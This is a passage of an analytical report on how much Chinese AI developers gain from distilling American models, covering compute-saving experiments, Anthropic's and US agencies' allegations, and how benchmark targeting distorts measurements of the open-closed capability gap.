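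*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compared on-policy distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning, accounting for compute. Across nine variants, no outside teacher transferred its skill efficiently, and students generally did better with reinforcement learning. The only teacher that consistently worked well was a version of the student already trained with reinforcement learning. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model that had already finished post-training scored 39.6% at the start and slightly lower after training with each of three larger teachers.

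Differences in how far along the students were may explain why these experiments failed when DeepSeek succeeded with R1 as a teacher. Qwen2.5-32B had little training in long reasoning before DeepSeek gave it R1's traces, while Qwen3-4B and the fine-tuned Olmo had already learned to reason. The results fit the idea that an outside teacher helps most at the beginning and much less once the student has learned to reason at length. They do not prove it, since the experiments also differ in method, and an unfamiliar teacher may be less of a problem in fine-tuning on text than in on-policy distillation.

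When the teachers are a developer's own specialist models, the resources used to train them are part of the developer's total. Counting only the last stage can make the method look very efficient. Ma and colleagues' student reached its teachers' level with about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each. But the specialists had already used 150,000 to 175,000 samples each, and including these removes the apparent saving in samples. Training the specialists in parallel still has practical advantages, and the combined model scored higher.

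### How much compute does a teacher save?

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that a follower could use several times less compute by training on a stronger model's outputs, while keeping about 95% of its performance across a broad set of tests. It calls the evidence patchy and the estimate weak.

Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, which Ai2 trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen3 32B. The two models have about the same number of weights, so by the rule of thumb Olmo used about a sixth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper bound on the saving from distillation, because Olmo's pipeline also included other improvements. But Ai2 did not train a version of Olmo without teachers for comparison. The difference in tokens also comes from pretraining, whereas Olmo was trained on other models' traces mostly afterwards. Qwen3 may have had teachers too, since Ettinger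 and colleagues say that Qwen distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from its largest one.

The two models also perform differently. Epoch AI says that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple tests, but Ettinger and colleagues claim only that it narrowed the gap. Even Olmo 3.1, which leads Qwen3 32B by 7 points on AIME 2025, trails it by 7 on LiveCodeBench and about 10 on GPQA. The sixfold figure could therefore overstate or understate the savings from using a teacher model.

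Epoch AI also points to OpenAI's mini models, which, judging by their speed, may be several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But human preference is a poor test of equal capability, as the crowd workers' ratings in 2023 showed, and Epoch AI notes that the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks. Unlike an outside follower, OpenAI also has full access to the models it distills.

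Results on a single benchmark can suggest far larger savings. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek's student models needed several times less pretraining compute than other models with similar scores on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. Solving mathematics problems depends on a way of working that a student can learn from examples, while science questions also require knowledge, which comes mostly from pretraining and takes up capacity in a model's weights.

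If Epoch AI's 95% threshold is applied to one test at a time, the saving in size depends heavily on the test. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-weight student retains 95% of R1's score with about a fifth as many weights per token. Even the 32-billion-weight student, which uses nearly as many weights per token as R1, falls short on AIME (91%) and GPQA Diamond (87%), so the experiment shows no saving on those two tests.

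*Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It trained students with and without a teacher during pretraining, and each pair had the same starting weights, data order and training budget. An ordinary student's prediction error, measured in bits per byte of text, was 2.6% lower with the largest teacher than without one. If, for illustration, doubling the training compute would have lowered the error by 3%, the teacher had the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 1.8. This does not count the compute needed to run the teacher, and the change in a student's general prediction error may say little about how much its reasoning improved.

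A several-fold saving is plausible for reasoning skills, but no experiment has measured the saving across broad capabilities with the teacher as the only difference. The factor of 2 to 5 assumed earlier for a teacher's contribution is therefore still a guess.

### Where teachers enter a modern pipeline

A teacher's value also depends on how much training the student does after it stops copying the teacher. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) that outside models matter mainly in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, where the student first learns reasoning patterns from their traces. The datasets typically contain around a million prompts, and writing good ones is often the hardest part, especially when they have to suit later reinforcement learning.

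Lambert was answering a claim that Chinese laboratories use the strongest closed models as teachers during reinforcement learning. He thinks this would cost too much, and that using a model to grade attempts is messy and would not help much. He sees more value in distillation when a developer enters a new field, such as the research-level physics of the CritPt benchmark, where American laboratories are far ahead. A first set of answers from a frontier model gives the developer a starting point. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning to reach the level of a model such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

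Lambert expects the share of performance that comes from distillation to keep shrinking. Before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, fine-tuning supplied most of the improvement over the base model. Now a larger part comes from later stages, and the best open-weight models are good enough to serve as teachers. Lambert gives no figures for these shares, but he works at Ai2 and has first-hand experience of how difficult such a recipe is to build.

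Olmo's scores support him only in part. On IFBench, almost half of the final score came after the fine-tuning stage, and most of that came from reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, Olmo had 66 of its final 78 points after fine-tuning. Its predecessor OLMo 2, which had no comparable training in reasoning, scored 0.9%. Ai2 stopped the last run for lack of compute while the model was still improving, so a lab with more compute might have gained more from reinforcement learning.

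Such a breakdown cannot show how far Olmo would have got without teachers. The first stage is credited with the easy gains, even if a later stage could have produced them on its own, as reinforcement learning did for R1-Zero. Fine-tuning could also be necessary even if it contributed little to the final result, because reinforcement learning may fail to improve a model that gets nothing right.

### What would still work without a teacher

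Most of a pretraining recipe would still work for a laboratory with no model to copy, because network designs, training software and methods of removing duplicate text do not depend on a teacher model. It is less certain that the mid-training recipe would work, because Olmo 3's base model was trained on instruction data and reasoning traces at this stage. Ai2 also made a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, but even that variant had been trained on such traces.

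Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can work without a teacher if the base model is strong enough. R1-Zero is the best evidence, although the training data of its base model, V3, contained some answers from OpenAI's models. Other rewards depend on a judge, which can come from outside the laboratory. When Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on general conversation, it used Alibaba's Qwen3 32B to score the answers. A laboratory without access to such a model would have needed human judges or a judge model of its own.

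A developer can also do multi-teacher distillation without outside help, as long as the first fine-tuning did not depend on such help. Ma and colleagues' recipe does not fully meet this condition, because its starting model learned from the outputs of other developers' models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

The first laboratory to build a reasoning model would have had to produce its own reasoning traces for fine-tuning, because no other model could supply them. DeepSeek produced its own when it used R1-Zero's outputs to train R1. Training R1-Zero took less than 4% as many chip-hours as training V3. A laboratory that already has a strong base model and knows the method can therefore produce its own traces with little compute compared with what the base model required.

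Training the teacher can take most of the compute needed to produce a small model. The recipe for DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student requires R1, and producing V3 and R1 took about 2.9 million chip-hours. The student might have reached the same performance without R1, but this is unlikely with the methods DeepSeek used, because reinforcement learning did not match distillation even at 32 billion weights. An outsider estimating the compute required for the first small reasoning model should therefore include the compute for a large one, unless there is evidence that the developer did not need one.

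## Reports and traces of distillation from closed models

The experiments show how much a teacher can help a student, but they don't show which followers learned from a rival's closed model. Developers rarely disclose this in their recipes, so the evidence comes from the companies that own the teachers, from governments, from Chinese documents and from the behavior of the student models. Whether the owner allowed the training matters in law, but the follower's compute figures are biased either way, because they leave out work that the leader paid for.

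### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of training on the outputs of its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to them more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's answer. Most of the requests concerned reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. Some of DeepSeek's requests were for Claude to grade answers against set criteria, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in the same month that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models.

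In June, Anthropic added an allegation against Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives the details. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave new counts for five of them. The last column of the table compares each count with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models.

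| Company | Period | Exchanges, at least | Multiple of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.2 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 4 |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | 16 |
| Alibaba | 22 April–5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 36 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 189 |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 29 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 15 |
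| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 4 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 0.5 |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. SCSP cautions that the February and June figures are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

Anthropic probably identified the right companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports export controls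 against China.

The logs are weaker evidence of what the companies did with the answers. Anthropic states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows. It could observe more of what SenseTime, another of the seven, did, because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to monitor training runs.

### The American agencies and the Reuters review

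On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the much stronger claim that distillation was the "critical core" of AI development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, rather than a supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is poor support, because a company can collect a huge amount of data and learn little from it. The agencies' list of teacher models for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download, so not every item on the list is evidence of copying from a closed model.

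In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carried the story, the documents show distillation spreading from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. The article describes three research papers:

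- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, which they then used to train a smaller model.

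The researchers described the work themselves, so this evidence does not depend on an American company's logs. It shows that the practice is common and that some who did it did not hide it. But the three papers concern research projects and small models, and GPT-4o was an old teacher model by 2026, so they provide little evidence about how Alibaba or Moonshot trained its best model.

Three people who spoke anonymously to Reuters disagreed about how much distillation matters. One, an American official, said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The other two, who are familiar with the Chinese developers' operations, called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

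The timing gives the official's view only limited support. SCSP reproduces a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. From approximate values on the chart, SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so some of the narrowing presumably came earlier, and the gap then widened while the campaigns continued. But Chinese developers may have used American outputs before anyone tracked it, and the gap might have widened more without distillation. SCSP warns that the index cannot separate Chinese engineering from the effects of distillation.

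### How the companies and Chinese officials replied

Few of the public replies address the exchange counts. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials at meetings in Chengdu in July defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

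On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model on general sale. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train Kimi K3. The most specific reply came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, and addressed only distillation from Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported it the next day. Xian noted that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and said sarcastically that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days.

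### Could Fable 5 have taught Kimi K3?

In September the agencies again accused Moonshot of extracting "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. The dates make it unlikely that this data contributed much to K3, although Xian's reply overstates the case.

Fable 5 was available before July. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts its launch 37 days before K3's. Xian probably counted from Fable 5's return, because American export curbs took it off the market for part of June. With that gap, Moonshot would have had a few days in June and two weeks in July to use the model.

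Two weeks is enough to collect a useful dataset. Anthropic's count for Moonshot between May and July averages 250,000 exchanges a day, which would come to about 3.8 million in 15 days. Fine-tuning can also be quick. DeepSeek-V3's post-training used 5,000 chip-hours, which is less than three hours on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train the model. K3 is about four times as large and no doubt had far more post-training, but Moonshot could have added some Fable data to a nearly finished model without having to train the whole model in 15 days.

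That was hardly enough time for Moonshot to build on the data with the long work of filtering and reinforcement learning that follows a first round of fine-tuning. Lambert concludes from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on K3 or on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, though it could help later models. The agencies may have had such later models in mind, since Moonshot has continued to release new versions of K3.

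Anthropic's report does not support the accusation either. It says that the misuse it found involved weaker Claude models, except in one distillation case. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up and turned to other models. It says Moonshot's exchanges were overwhelmingly with Opus, the class of models below Fable. The agencies may have had other sources, but Anthropic, which has the best view of Fable's traffic, did not say in September that K3 was distilled from Fable.

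None of this rules out that K3 learned from Claude. Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February, five months before K3's release. An answer collected from Opus that spring could have gone through every later stage of the recipe. Xian's argument applies only to Fable, and the case that K3 learned from Opus is much stronger than the case for Fable.

### The teachers listed for DeepSeek

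The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a similar problem with dates, which affects most of the models listed, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At most four of the twelve, all from OpenAI, could have been available when R1 came out in January 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, after the period the agencies give.

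The list of twelve also omits o1, the most relevant teacher, since R1 became famous for matching it in mathematics and programming. The agencies say in general terms that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but mathematics is not among the specific skills they list, which include legal work, creative writing, question answering and acting as an assistant. Data on these skills could have made DeepSeek's later models more useful, but they do little to explain how the first R1 learned to solve exam problems. DeepSeek's account of reinforcement learning remains the better explanation for that.

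Errors in the list make the advisory a poor basis for correcting the cost or compute figures for a particular model, because it does not separate the data that went into the original R1 from data that DeepSeek collected months later. The errors do not show that DeepSeek never used OpenAI's models.

### Models that call themselves Claude

Some Chinese models have told users that they are Claude, and many readers take this as proof of distillation. Lambert explains that a student model fine-tuned on a teacher's text also picks up phrases that recur there, such as the teacher's name. Lambert thinks that training on answers without the reasoning would probably not have this effect. If so, the wrong name is a sign that the developer had obtained Claude's reasoning.

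A model can acquire the name Claude in other ways, however. People post conversations with Claude on the web, and a developer that collects web pages will collect some of them. A developer may also train on outputs from another open model that had learned from Claude. Some programs built for Claude start with a prompt that identifies the model as Claude, even if the user has connected a different one.

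In its September report, Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's, including almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with selected users of programming tools. If this is correct, a user who asked Kimi for its name and got the answer "Claude" may have been talking to Claude. In that case, the answer would be evidence about Moonshot's service rather than Kimi's training. To rule this out, testers have to download the weights and run the model themselves, whether they are looking for traces of distillation or measuring a follower's capability.

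A model that gives its correct name may still have been trained on a rival model's outputs, because a developer can remove the rival's name from training data with a simple search.

DeepSeek attributes the OpenAI answers in V3's training data to ordinary web pages and denies adding any on purpose in the last phase of pretraining. This is plausible, because such answers had been spreading across the web for two years when DeepSeek trained V3, but outsiders cannot confirm it without the training data, which DeepSeek has not released. The denial also covers only the last phase of pretraining, and most deliberate distillation happens after pretraining.

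Intent matters less for reading a recipe than it does in the political dispute, because a model that picks up worked solutions from the web by accident still gets help that the first laboratory did not have. But this help comes from training later, and a leader that collected web data in 2024 had the same pages. Contamination therefore distorts a comparison with GPT-3 or GPT-4 much more than one between two models of the same year.

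### How much data, and how much learning?

The volumes that Anthropic reports are large compared with what experiments needed. Suppose each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 7,500 tokens, and each of the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's distillation of R1 contained 5,000:

MiniMax: 13,000,000 × 7,500 ≈ 100 billion tokens

R1's students: 800,000 × 5,000 = 4 billion tokens

On these assumptions, MiniMax collected about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek needed to turn ordinary open models into strong reasoners. If each exchange had only 1,000 tokens, which would fit the agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", the ratio would be about 3. Either amount would be enough for distillation to meaningfully improve MiniMax's models.

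The expense was also small for a company of MiniMax's size. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price of Fable 5.1's output, 100 billion tokens would cost $5 million, less than 4% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. The data were worth that expense if they helped even modestly.

But an exchange is not a training example. When a model works as an agent, each step can be a separate exchange, so a single programming task may need dozens. At 50 exchanges per task, 13 million exchanges would cover only 260,000 tasks. Some of the exchanges in the September counts answered customers' requests, and Anthropic says Moonshot kept at least some of these. Z.ai made over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June, mostly to clean up data it had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude judge some answers and rewrite past conversations. Any of this can improve a dataset, but counting it all as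 copied reasoning would greatly exaggerate how much reasoning was copied.

Even a small number of examples can matter. The Shanghai Jiao Tong project in the Reuters review appears to be the o1 replication that solved one more AIME problem than o1-preview, and it used 10,750 examples. DeepSeek's February count, the lowest in the table, is 14 times as large. Lambert doubts that the data had much effect on DeepSeek's models, and suspects that DeepSeek used it to start off an internal model or for a small experiment. He could still be right, because DeepSeek had been training its own reasoning models for a year, whereas the model in the Shanghai project had little training in long reasoning and could gain a lot from a few thousand examples.

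The follower must also do its own work to turn outputs into a better model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes capturing and scaling up synthetic data as a large part of the daily work of improving models. Ai2 found that more fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning made Olmo 3 worse until Ai2 changed how it used the data. A follower with 151 million exchanges may have the same problem, and exchange counts cannot show whether it does.

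Only an experiment could measure the capability gained, such as Moonshot training K3 again without the Claude data and comparing the two models. Anthropic comes closest to offering such a measurement, saying its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains in programming, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This supports the claim that the campaigns could have helped. But Anthropic's report does not identify the student models or give the size of the gains, so we can't use it to estimate how much they helped or to narrow the range of 2 to 5 assumed earlier for the compute a teacher saves.

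Followers may also have used the leader's models for research and engineering work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build the systems in which it trains its models and to advance research on network design. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and revise its internal software. This kind of help leaves no trace in a training dataset, and a ban on distillation would not end it. Leaders use their own models in the same way, so this help gives a follower no advantage over a current leader. However, the first laboratory to reach a given level had only weaker models to help it.

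### How far behind would followers be without American inputs?

The extent of distillation matters to debates about slowing AI development. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a LessWrong post from 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose asking instead how far behind Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They divide the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown ones (domestic chips, talent and data) and US-derived ones (smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning tasks, espionage, returning staff, and the use of American models in research). They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and would be comparatively easy to stop.

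Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. The measured lag would then be a poor guide to how soon Chinese companies could overtake American ones.

A rough calculation shows how much could be at stake. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. Suppose that distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by a factor k, and that effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year. Taking the teacher away would then lengthen the lag to:

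7 + 12 × log₁₀(k) months

The lag is about 11 months with k = 2 and about 15 with k = 5. If the frontier grows only fivefold a year, these lags become about 12 and 19 months. So distillation could explain anything from a modest part to most of how close the followers are to the frontier, and the reports from companies and governments are not enough to determine how much.

A real model's capability is hard to divide into homegrown and US-derived parts. In *America First*, mtslive considers it certain that Kimi K3 borrows something from American models, but points out that American laboratories also use network designs that Chinese ones pioneered. mtslive asks how anyone could quantify the separate contributions, and settles for one independent researcher's rough estimate. The parts also interact, because a good teacher model helps a team more when the team's base model is strong. The loss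 from removing the teacher therefore depends on what the team can do without it.

The proposal also leaves in place some help that a reader of recipes would need to remove. If American laboratories slowed down tomorrow, Chinese developers would still have today's open models, published methods and stored outputs, and would know that everything achieved so far is possible. The first laboratory to reach today's level started with none of that. Even a reliable answer to tilmanr and Schaeffer's question would therefore show only how well followers can continue from today's level, which is easier than reaching it first.

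## Benchmark comparisons: public tests, private tests and targeting

Outsiders rely mostly on benchmark scores to judge whether a follower's model is as capable as the leader's, and the answer depends heavily on the benchmark. In late October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed model by 3 points on one version of a widely used index. Four days later, a new version of the index came out, and the unchanged Kimi model trailed by 12 points.

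### How a developer can target a test

The crudest way to target a test is to train on its questions. This can happen by accident, because public questions and answers spread across the web and get into pretraining data. A model that has memorized an answer scores a point without gaining any ability.

Training on tasks that resemble the test is harder to judge. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by building many reinforcement learning environments that closely mimic the test tasks. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer terminal, paired with a program that scores what the model does there. The model learns something from this training, but the skill may not carry over to work that the test's makers did not think of. Favoring the subjects a test covers when choosing training data has a similar effect.

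A developer can also choose favorable settings. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its Intelligence Index at the lowest effort setting and 58 at the highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That difference is larger than the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A follower can therefore partly make up for a weaker model by letting it work longer.

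*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new environments and datasets, which followers buy later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks people who focus on distillation overlook this. He expects Chinese laboratories to keep up on any test that someone can turn into an environment or imitate with one. If he is right, estimating the leader's costs from a follower's accounts gives too low a figure, even when both trained on the same tasks.

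Followers also save on deciding what to train for, because they can leave much of the harder work of creating benchmarks to others. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) says that raising a score is expensive but well understood, while how to create a meaningful benchmark at the frontier is much less clear.

### How far behind open models are on published tests

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its Capabilities Index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2). The seven-month lag used in earlier calculations instead compares Chinese models with American ones and goes back to 2023.

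A lag of four months is not equivalent to a gap of 8 points, since OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 more than eight months apart. This may be partly because the gap in points grows between open releases, while the lag is measured only on the day an open model comes out.

Cloutier and colleagues measured the lag differently in August 2026. They divided the history of language models into three eras, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic, and chose a separate set of benchmarks for each. They scaled the scores so that the best result in each era was 100, averaged them into a composite, and then measured how long open models took to match the era's first closed model.

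| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months taken | Average days between closed releases | Closed releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 | 213 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 51 | 2.9 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | 51 | 3.6 |

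The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column is the time taken divided by the average interval between releases.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era, but this trend is based on three points, and the last one depends on a judgment. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, but they date the agentic era from Opus 4.5 because most experts do. If the era is dated from GPT-5.2 instead, the time fell from 8.5 months to 6, or by about 30%.

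The leading labs also sped up. By the time an open model matched the first closed model of its era, OpenAI and Anthropic had typically had time for two or three more releases, and this number has risen slightly. The count is rough because releases differ in size. Still, a follower that takes half as long to match a given model is not necessarily closer to the current frontier.

The lag between release dates can also understate the lag in development. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They put the delay for Claude Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5. If Moonshot released K3 as soon as it was ready, and the two models are at the same level, Moonshot was about 150 days behind Anthropic in training a model of that level.

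Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 to K3 for their daily work, even though K3 may score higher on their composite. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products, such as Claude Code, and largely to the limits of benchmarks as a proxy for real work. One firm's preference is weak evidence, especially since its staff compared whole products rather than just the models, but it agrees with Lambert's experience. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he judges closed models more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. As one sign of this, he mentions elsewhere that users have to clear an open model's working memory more often during long tasks.

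### What a small inflation does to the lag and the cost

Epoch AI's scores show how sensitive a lag is to targeting. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Of these two closed models, Gemini 3 Pro was the first to reach K2.6's level, so by this comparison K2.6 was 5.1 months behind.

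Suppose, for illustration, that targeting had added 2 points to K2.6's score. Its general capability would then correspond to 149.6, which GPT-5 had already passed, and the lag would be 8.4 months. The 2 added points would have made the measured lag more than three months too short. Outsiders would not notice an error of this size, because Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

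The same inflation makes the recipe look cheaper. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's scores rose by 8.2 points in 259 days, or 11.6 points a year. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier examples, 2 points correspond to a factor of:

10^(2 / 11.6) ≈ 1.5

Suppose the final training run cost $10 million. A reader would assume that a model scoring 151.6 costs that much, but with the same methods the follower would have needed about $15 million to reach that level. By this conversion, the factor of 1.2 to 2 assumed earlier for targeting inflates the score by about 1 to 3.5 points. Estimates of catch-up progress that rely on such scores can contain the same error.

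### The October revision of the Artificial Analysis index

When a test changes but the models stay the same, the change provides a natural experiment on targeting. Artificial Analysis made such a change to its index in 2026 by giving more weight to private tests, whose questions or answers are not public. In September it doubled their share of the index to 40% to keep laboratories from gaming the results, and on 27 October it raised the share to 60% with version 5.

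Kimi K3.1 Pro had come out four days earlier. Artificial Analysis' page *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which still used version 4.3, gave it 55 points and ranked it fourth among 215 models in its price class. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that no open-weight model, or one about to become open, had scored so highly against the frontier before. The table compares the scores he listed with those from version 5.

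| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |

Newer rivals cannot explain this drop, since all four models were already on the first list. Losing access to teacher models cannot explain it either, because Moonshot had finished training K3.1 Pro before either score. Different effort settings could explain some of the smaller changes, but Artificial Analysis confirms that the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12.

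It counted K3.1 Pro as open although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best models that anyone could download on 27 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and also below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Counting only models with released weights more than doubles the measured gap between open and closed models.

### Did private questions expose targeting?

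If Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro to do well on public questions, the gap should be largest on the private tests. Artificial Analysis's methodology gives the weight of each test and identifies the private ones. From these weights and the models' scores, one can calculate where most of the 12-point gap comes from. K3.1 Pro's FrontierCode score comes from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the revision.

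| Test | Private? | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | Yes | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

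These four tests account for about 11.5 of the 12 points, and the two public ones contribute more than the two private ones. The other five tests make up half of the index but together contribute almost nothing, although private tests carry 35 of their 50 percentage points of weight. Memorized public questions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason K3.1 Pro did so much better on the old index.

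Artificial Analysis added or replaced all four tests in version 5. It kept four of the other five and made only a light revision to the fifth. Targeting in a broader sense is therefore still possible. A developer seeking a high score on the index can train its model on the kinds of task it contains, including those in private tests, once it knows their format. The model loses that advantage when the index adds new kinds of task.

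K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model works in a computer terminal. Its score was 33 points lower, at 34%, on Terminal-Bench-Science, which also has models work in a terminal but on research problems from fields such as biology and physics. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the science test, which is at most 4 points below its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, since no model scored above 67% there.

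Moonshot may have trained heavily on ordinary terminal tasks, or K3.1 Pro may have less scientific knowledge. In either case, the model's recipe would be good evidence of what it takes to reach the frontier in ordinary terminal work, but in scientific research it would be the recipe for a much weaker model.

Targeting explains the HLE-Diamond result less well. The test is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which had been public since early 2025 and was already part of the index. Developers had plenty of time to prepare, yet K3.1 Pro trailed Opus 5.5 by 31 points. Half of the questions test knowledge, which a model acquires mostly in pretraining, so the gap may reflect Anthropic's larger computing budget more than Moonshot's preparation for tests.

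### Harder questions widen a gap by themselves

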